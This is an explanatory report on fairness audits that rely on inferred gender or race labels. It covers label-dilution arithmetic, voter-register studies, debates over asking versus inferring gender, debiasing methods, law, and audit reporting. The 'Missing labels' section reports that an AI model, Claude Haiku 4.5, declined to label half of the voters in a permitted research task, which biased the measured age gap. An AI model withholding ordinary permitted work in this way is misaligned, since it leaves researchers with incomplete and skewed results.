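Adding a third label helps only if it is accurate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of non-binary applicants and wrongly labels 7.5% of everyone else "non-binary". The group labelled non-binary then contains 140 non-binary people and 735 women and men. Its selection rate is 26.8%, so a 20-point disadvantage for non-binary applicants appears to be only about 3 points.

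### What happened when researchers knew the true labels

Researchers can measure how far real labels shift a result only with a dataset that contains an outcome, a guessed label and the true label. Two 2026 studies used North Carolina's voter register, where people state their own race.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied the kind of test that insurance regulators are considering, a regression with a separate coefficient for each racial group. They proved that replacing true labels with guesses turns each coefficient into a mixture:

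coefficient for guessed group j = Σₖ (n_k→j / ñ_j) × βₖ,

where βₖ is the true effect for group k, n_k→j is the number of people from group k whom the tool places in group j, and ñ_j is the total number it places there. With two groups, this reduces to the attenuation formula. The result holds for any protected attribute, but like that formula it leaves out errors that are related to the outcome.

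They then matched about 1.85 million voters with average car insurance prices for people of the same age and gender in the same postcode area, and guessed each voter's race from their first name, surname and location. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, and 86% of those labelled White had reported being White. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums about $2.66 a month higher than White voters.

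Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of mixing by replacing each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race and running the regression on the guessed labels. The gap shrank to $1.71, close to the $1.59 that the two-group formula gives. With the actual premiums, it grew to $3.42, 29% more than the true figure. They attribute the difference to errors that vary by area. The tool is more likely to label people Black in areas where many residents are Black, and its errors were related to local prices even after adjusting for income, poverty and unemployment. For Asian voters in the same data, the guessed labels shrank the gap from $2.04 to $1.77, so the direction of the bias varied even within one study.

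Pipal and colleagues drew a sample of 19,998 voters and compared many more methods. In this sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When the researchers gave each voter a single label, every tool understated this gap, by 36% to 65%. Weighting by probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%. From the hiring example, one would expect weighting to understate the gap more if party depends much more on race than on having a typically Black or White name.

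Weighting can estimate a group's size well but still compare that group poorly with another. With one tool's probabilities, it estimated the Black share of the sample to within 0.3 percentage points but missed 61% of the registration gap.

Only BIRDiE, a statistical model that uses the outcome as well as the race probabilities, came close. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to party. Suppose that 20% of the people with one surname are Black and 31% are Democrats, while for another surname the figures are 60% and 52%. Under that assumption, a 40-point difference in the share of Black voters produces a 21-point difference in the share of Democrats, so the full gap between Black and White voters must be about 52 points. BIRDiE does something similar with thousands of names at once. Its main version came within 3 points of the true gap with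 each of three sets of race probabilities.

The model was less reliable with other settings. When it estimated party rates separately for each county from surname probabilities alone, it understated the gap by 12 points. Disagreement between versions of the model was a useful warning because it was largest where the errors were worst, and an auditor could measure it without knowing anyone's race. But as Pipal and colleagues point out, versions that agree may still all be wrong.

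### Missing labels

In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to label half of the voters in the four racial groups it was scored on. It labelled 89.3% of the rest correctly, the highest accuracy of any tool, so a researcher choosing by accuracy would probably have picked it.

White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, the largest error of any method. About 4.4 of those years came from the voters it left unlabelled. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so those who remained were younger on average. Pipal and colleagues suggest that younger people may have more distinctive first names, but they can't confirm this with their data. Reweighting the labelled voters to restore the right racial proportions would not fix the error,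 because the missing voters differed in age from others of the same race.

When the researchers used another tool to fill in the labels Haiku had left blank, the error in the age difference almost disappeared. For party registration, the combination did worse than Haiku alone because it added the other tool's mistakes. So whether it was better to guess or to leave a label blank depended on the outcome being studied.

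An audit of a hiring program could go wrong in the same way. If a classifier doesn't label women whose CVs mostly mention technical work, and the program favours such CVs, the remaining women will have a lower selection rate than women as a whole, and the measured gap will be too large even if every label is correct.

Another 2,000 voters in the sample reported a race that none of the tools could return, such as American Indian or multiracial. Any label they received was therefore wrong, and 71% of the labels from a tool that used only surnames were "White". Leaving these voters out changed none of the conclusions about Black and White voters. As in the hiring example with non-binary applicants, people outside the categories can have almost no effect on an audit's main comparison, but the audit doesn't measure how they fared.

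### Why the evidence from race transfers only in part

The mixture formula is arithmetic, so it applies to gender as well as race, but the sizes and directions of the errors may not carry over. The geographic errors that inflated the insurance gap arise because Black and White Americans often live in different places, whereas women and men mostly share neighbourhoods. In text, occupation and topic are more likely to cause similar errors. Guessing race from names is also harder than guessing gender from Western first names, so a gender audit of a mostly Western population should show less dilution than the voter study.

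BIRDiE's successful correction is harder to transfer because it needs a proxy that, after accounting for location, is related to the outcome only through the protected attribute. First names are a doubtful candidate because they also give clues to age, which can affect pay and hiring. The wording of a CV is a worse candidate because the audited program scores it directly, so wording affects the outcome even when the program ignores gender.

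Pipal and colleagues know of no validated method for correcting gender gaps measured with guessed labels. Genderize.io supplies a probability with each guess, but they stress that a list of probabilities is not a method for estimating a gap. Their gender tests measured only how often the labels were right, so the size of the error in a gender audit remains untested. They advise researchers to check the direction of the bias on a subsample of people whose gender is known.

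## Should an auditor ask for gender, infer it or do without it?

To check guessed labels, an auditor has to find some people who will state their gender. If the auditor can do that, they could perhaps ask everyone instead of guessing. If they can't ask anyone, they have to guess without checking the guesses or find a method that needs no labels.

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people, most of them at technology companies, who test software for bias or know the rules for doing so. Almost all described getting demographic data as a significant barrier. Gender was less of a problem than race, because virtually every company that collected its own data had data on gender. Outside consultants and firms that sell software to other businesses had the least access, and some had to make recommendations without seeing the client's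 data.

### Asking people

Larson's *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (2017) contains the guideline, quoted by Devinney and colleagues, that makes self-identification the "gold standard". Larson's reasons are that most people will answer candidly and that asking respects their autonomy. The answers still need interpreting, because a 76-year-old who has always lived in the United States and a 20-year-old who has just moved from Turkey to Germany may mean different things by "female".

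In an earlier study of writing, Larson gave participants an empty text box for their gender and got eight different answers. Larson put "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" in one group and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" in the other. The published article calls the groups Gender F and Gender M so that readers won't take them for natural categories. Larson concedes that the study still ended up with two genders, but readers can see how. If the form had offered only "male" and "female", readers couldn't have known whether anyone wanted to give a different answer.

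Every format for a gender question has drawbacks. Larson warns that people may find the option "other" insulting, and that a very long list is impractical and may reveal to participants that the study is about gender. A text box avoids both problems, but someone then has to group the answers, which requires a theory of gender. Fixed options can also mislead the analyst. Andrus and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on a social media platform with four settings: "male", "female", "custom" and "unknown". The interviewee had warned coworkers that "custom" doesn't mean non-binary, and that "unknown" covers people who never answered as well as people who declined.

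Many people don't answer. A participant from the US finance industry said lenders may run optional surveys but get very few replies. When another team asked users of a social media platform whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse, the users asked, "what are you not showing me?" Companies also have reasons not to ask. Several interviewees said lawyers worried about holding evidence of discrimination that the company had no plan to fix.

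Even if everyone cooperates, there may be too few non-binary people to support a conclusion. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 applicants are non-binary, and the program selects 30% of the women and men. If the auditor asks a random 400 applicants, about eight will be non-binary. A program that treated those eight like everyone else would still reject all of them about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ = 0.058), so even eight rejections out of eight would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

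Members of small groups are also easy to identify. If an employer reports that it rejected both of its non-binary applicants, anyone who knows who applied may be able to work out who those two were. One protection is to limit who sees the answers. At the lenders in Andrus and colleagues' study, a separate compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it was discriminatory, so the engineers never saw anyone's race. But the engineers also learned little about what their models were doing wrong.

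### Inferring gender

Sometimes an auditor has only the texts. The writers may be anonymous or impossible to reach, or the records may be years old. Inference takes little effort and doesn't require the writers to reply. Andrus and colleagues found that most of their interviewees who inferred demographics did so for content, for example by predicting the gender of a text's author.

Abdelhalim and colleagues' study of bus travel in Washington made good use of inference, because the transit agency had far more names than self-reports. The guesses from names matched 94% of those self-reports. Suppose that 94% of the people in each guessed group belonged there and that the errors were unrelated to travel habits. By the formula for diluted gaps, a true difference of 10 percentage points between women and men would then appear as 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 points. That is accurate enough for planning bus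 routes but not for drawing conclusions about an individual passenger, and it gives no information about non-binary passengers.

Guesses are also useful when an auditor needs to know how people are perceived. One consultant described a system whose problems arose from how users perceived one another's race, but warned that a company could face a backlash if it guessed everyone's race.

Attitudes to inference depended heavily on the industry. Lenders routinely inferred race, following their regulator's example. An interviewee in hiring, where employers already collect demographic data, said their firm "would be deeply opposed to doing that in this context". Others objected less to estimating a group figure, such as the percentage of women in a dataset, than to labelling individuals. Companies were also unsure whether they would have to disclose an inferred label to a person who asked to see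 their data, so some were reluctant to create one.

Andrus and colleagues suggest treating a proxy as a rough signal, so that a large disparity leads to a closer look. They fear that people will get used to a proxy and stop thinking about its weaknesses. This advice works better for large gaps than small ones. It also assumes that no one will stop looking when a proxy shows no gap, although errors in labels can hide a gap as easily as they can create one.

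### Doing without labels

*What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to reduce bias in an occupation classifier without telling the classifier or its developers anyone's gender. The method uses word embeddings of people's names. These embeddings reflect social associations, so names common among women tend to have similar embeddings. The method averages the embeddings of a person's first name and surname to get a single list of numbers, n.

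Training normally minimises a penalty for wrong answers, L. The new method minimises

L + λP,

where P measures how strongly the classifier's success depends on people's names and λ sets how much that matters. To calculate P, let p be the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation. For each occupation c, the method computes the covariance between p and n among people in that occupation:

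v_c = average of (p − p̄_c)(n − n̄_c),

where the bars mark averages for the occupation. P is the average length of v_c over all occupations. If the classifier is less sure about surgeons with names like "Nancy" than about other surgeons, v_c is far from zero and training pushes the classifier to change. A second version sorts the names into clusters and penalises differences between the clusters.

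The classifier never receives a name, and the employer doesn't need names after training. A woman called Alex can therefore benefit even though her name is a weak clue to her gender. The same penalty works for race and for combinations of race and gender, because names correlate with both.

Romanov and colleagues tested the method on census records, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each gap below is the difference between groups in the rate of correct answers, combined over the two income classes as a root mean square.

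| Penalty | Correct answers, averaged over the two classes | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 29.9 points | 12.0 points |
| Name clusters (λ = 2) | 79.3% | 25.9 points | 8.5 points |
| Covariance (λ = 2) | 79.0% | 16.3 points | 8.0 points |

The covariance version nearly halved the gender gap and lowered accuracy by half a point. The records in this test had no names, so the researchers gave each person an invented first name that fitted their recorded race and gender. That made the test a favourable one, because real names are less reliable signs of either. On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, which include real names, they report that both versions reduced gender and race gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

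A 16-point gap remained in the census test. The records included gender, and the researchers say they could not have evaluated the method without those labels. A developer can use the method to make a classifier fairer without knowing anyone's gender, but an auditor can't use it to check whether the classifier is fair. The method may also do little for non-binary people, because first names rarely show that someone is non-binary.

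Swapping names and pronouns needs no labels either, but it tests only how the system responds to those markers. One practitioner in Andrus and colleagues' study used no personal data and worked with a client's staff and subject experts to diagram how discrimination could enter the client's system. For the earlier example of a program that rejects CVs with long employment gaps, such a diagram might well have identified the problem, but it would not have shown how much the problem lowered women's selection rate.

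### The case for ending inference

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) argues that designers should not build or use software that recognises gender from photographs and video. Keyes read 58 research papers on the technology and found that 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable and 60.3% treated it as a matter of physical features. Another 12 papers used such software to study people, mostly on social networks, and none mentioned transgender people.

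Keyes argues that adding transgender people to the training data, as some developers have done, doesn't address the main objection. On Keyes's account, to be trans is to show that a person's self-knowledge takes priority over what others assign, so a "trans-inclusive system for non-consensually defining someone's gender" is "a contradiction in ...". Keyes also rejects the defence that every technology has an error rate and trans people are few. Keyes calls it discrimination when the errors fall mainly on one group, and trans people already face similar errors almost everywhere else.

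Keyes suggests asking whether gender is the variable that matters. An advertiser who guesses gender to predict interests could look at interests directly. Researchers who need gender should ask people or use what they disclose.

In text, Keyes accepts the use of pronouns in a Twitter profile, informal self-descriptions such as "enby" (non-binary) and hashtags that trans people use. A program could then record "she/her" from a profile, but presumably could not label someone female because they write about recipes. The case is less clear for a biography that someone else may have written.

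Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 transgender people about software that recognises gender from faces, bodies or voices. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people it classified. Seven thought it would be worse for a machine to misgender them than for a person to. Some of them said a person can be corrected, and others said a computer's judgment would seem more objective. Three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be less bad because they would blame the machine or its designers.

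Participants feared practical harm as well as hurt feelings. One worried that the technology could reveal that someone is trans and put their job or safety at risk, and another imagined a government using it to track trans people. Hamidi and colleagues nevertheless don't go as far as Keyes. They are "not necessarily arguing for the elimination" of gender recognition, and recommend that systems tell people when they will be gendered, let them opt out and let them define their own gender.

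The interviewers described uses in marketing, security and robotics, not audits for discrimination. An audit that reports only totals avoids many of these harms, because it doesn't send anyone the wrong advertisement or stop them at a door. But it creates a list of guesses about people who didn't consent, and someone could use that list for another purpose. A few of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed doubted that their companies would use data collected for fairness tests only for those tests.

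Andrus and colleagues make the opposing argument in the title of their paper, that harm nobody measures may continue unnoticed. In one healthcare example they give, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the cause was a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis. If the hospital's data had left out language to avoid bias, they might never have found the problem. The researchers recommend that an organisation first decide what it wants to achieve and give its staff the power to act on what they find, rather than simply collect more data.

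This reply is strongest when an auditor wants to know whether women do worse than men. It is a much weaker argument for inferring the gender of trans and non-binary people. A two-label classifier's errors harm non-binary applicants most, and they gain almost nothing from the audit. There is a reasonable case for inferring gender to compare large groups of women and men when nobody can ask them. For trans and non-binary people, the evidence favours asking them and giving them a real choice to refuse.

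People's reactions to inference also depend on who will use the result. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. Their average comfort with 215 inferences was 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they were more curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort fell to 1.7 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

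Participants' comfort averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used an inference to improve its conversations, but only 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside apps used it to take actions. Participants didn't always welcome accurate inferences. One felt that an inference about legal records, related to gender identity, was "a little bit of a violation" because the subject was sensitive in the current political climate. The sample was small and familiar with AI, and nobody asked participants about audits. Users might trust an outside auditor more than an advertiser, or they might see the auditor as just another third party.

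### Combining a few answers with many guesses

An auditor can ask some people their gender and infer it for the rest. Suppose the employer's program again selects 30% of 1,000 women and 40% of 1,000 men, and a name tool correctly labels 98% of the women and 98% of the men. The auditor sorts the applicants into four groups by label and whether they were selected, then asks 100 randomly chosen people in each group their gender. Suppose everyone answers.

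| Pile | Applicants | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "female", selected | 302 | 294 |
| Labelled "male", selected | 398 | 6 |
| Labelled "female", rejected | 698 | 686 |
| Labelled "male", rejected | 602 | 14 |

The auditor doesn't know the last column but can estimate it. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among the people asked from the two selected piles, then

selected women ≈ 302 s₁ + 398 s₂.

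The same sum for the rejected piles gives the number of rejected women, and the rest are men. On average this recovers the true figures of 300 and 700, and therefore the 10-point gap. The method works even if the tool's errors are related to selection, because the auditor measures them separately for selected and rejected applicants.

The name tool's guesses make the estimate more precise. Its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 if the auditor asked a random 400 applicants and ignored the tool. With the poor classifier from the earlier example, which turned a 10-point gap into 34 points, 400 answers would still correct the result on average, but the standard error would be about 4.3 points, so the classifier would add no precision.

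*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) develops a related method in more detail for medicine. It covers audits in which every patient's group is on record but few patients have a confirmed diagnosis, because doctors need time to read each scan or file. The method uses the confirmed diagnoses to estimate how diagnosis relates to the model's prediction and other data, then fills in the diagnosis for everyone else. In two real audits, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of confirmed diagnoses would.

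Their method fills in missing outcomes, not missing genders, and assumes that the confirmed cases are a random sample. A hospital can meet that assumption by having doctors read randomly chosen scans, but an auditor can't make randomly chosen applicants reply. If rejected women are less willing to answer than rejected men, both the piles and the final gap will be wrong. The low response rates that Andrus and colleagues heard about make this a serious risk. The lender with the sparse survey used a simpler form of the same idea, using the replies only to validate data from other sources.

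### Letting people correct the guess

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, propose that a system should show people its guess about their gender and let them change it. They take the idea from conversation, where someone who has used the wrong pronoun can apologise and get it right the next time. Their design guesses gender from a photograph of a face and shows the user the result. The user has five seconds to replace the guess by typing "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and the system keeps its guess if they type nothing.

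The developers have built only an unreleased prototype. It cannot at first recognise any non-binary person, because its training photographs use only two gender labels. It could improve if users let the developers train it on their photographs and corrections.

A man could lie to such a system to get a discount meant for women. Quaresmini and Zanotti reply that nobody should use gender recognition to decide who gets a benefit or service, because its mistakes would shut trans women out. They also question why a system should guess a person's gender if it is going to ask anyway. That objection seems decisive for an audit, since asking without showing a guess is simpler and doesn't misgender anyone first. Silence is also a poor form of consent, because a person who missed the five-second window would be recorded as having confirmed the label. Letting people correct a guess is more useful where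 a company already holds inferred labels and can't avoid using them.

### What the law asks for

Legal categories often limit what an audit can show. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a published bias audit for automated hiring tools. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025), the audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. An impact ratio compares one group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. The audit must also state where the data came from and how many people's category is unknown. The city's rules let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, and a separate category for non-binary applicants could easily fall below that limit.

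US employers report the sex and race of their workers on a federal form called the EEO-1, and hiring firms told Andrus and colleagues that they often used its categories for their tests. One product manager complained that employment data had only two boxes for gender, which "just doesn't work for a lot of people", and was looking for ways to collect more. By contrast, the presidential order of January 2025 requires federal agencies to remove gender identity from their forms.

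European data protection law puts more weight on whether an organisation needs the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special" categories such as race, but not to gender, which is one reason Andrus and colleagues' interviewees usually had gender data. Britain's data protection regulator explains how organisations can lawfully use even special-category data to test for bias, but many companies preferred not to take the risk.

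Collecting gender data still requires a justification. In *Mousse* (January 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a railway company doesn't need to know whether customers are "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets. A company that wants this information for an audit would have to justify collecting it for that purpose. The same court's ruling on the Iranian refugee in Hungary concerned a public register, but it rested on people's right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. An auditor who stores guessed labels under people's names should expect some of those people to request corrections under that right.

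### What to put in an audit report

Larson gives four guidelines for research that uses gender as a variable. Researchers should explain what they mean by gender, use it only if their question requires it, explain how they assigned people to categories, and respect the difficulty some people have in answering when asked their gender. A reviewer worried that the second guideline would discourage tests for bias. Larson replied that such tests require gender and so satisfy that guideline, but that the other three still apply.

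Tomar adds rules for audits with incomplete data. These audits compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. In experiments on US census data, hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, so the 37.3% can't be taken as the effect of the missing labels. Some of the instability between seeds came from drawing different records each time. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods under comparison and kept them for measuring the results, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor can manage without them.

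Tomar's standard has nine items. Three describe the comparison: which methods the auditor considered, the rule for choosing between them, and which gave identical predictions. Three more help readers judge the result: how much it varies between reruns, how many labels were available, and whether some groups lost more labels than others. The last three concern who is worst affected: results for combinations such as race and sex, accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often the identity of that group changes.

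These rules assume that readers already know what the labels mean, so an audit that uses gender should also explain its labels. The table shows what the auditor in the four-pile example could write.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Whose gender | The applicants', not that of whoever wrote or edited their CVs |
| Source of the labels | A name tool for all 2,000 applicants, checked against self-reports from 400 chosen at random within the four piles |
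| Categories | The tool gave "female" or "male". The survey offered "woman", "man", "non-binary" and a text box |
| Who was left out | Everyone in the survey replied, and all answered "woman" or "man", so the audit can't show how anyone else fared |
| Possible error | The program selected men at a rate 10 points higher than women, with a 95% range of about 8 to 12 points |

Some people won't reply to a real survey, so the entry on who was left out should give the number who didn't, separately for selected and rejected applicants. The range in the last row covers only the chance involved in picking 400 people, not any difference between those who reply and those who don't. If the auditor has no self-reports, the last row should give the full range of gaps that the label errors allow. If that range includes zero, the auditor should report that the data can't show whether the program favours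 women or men.
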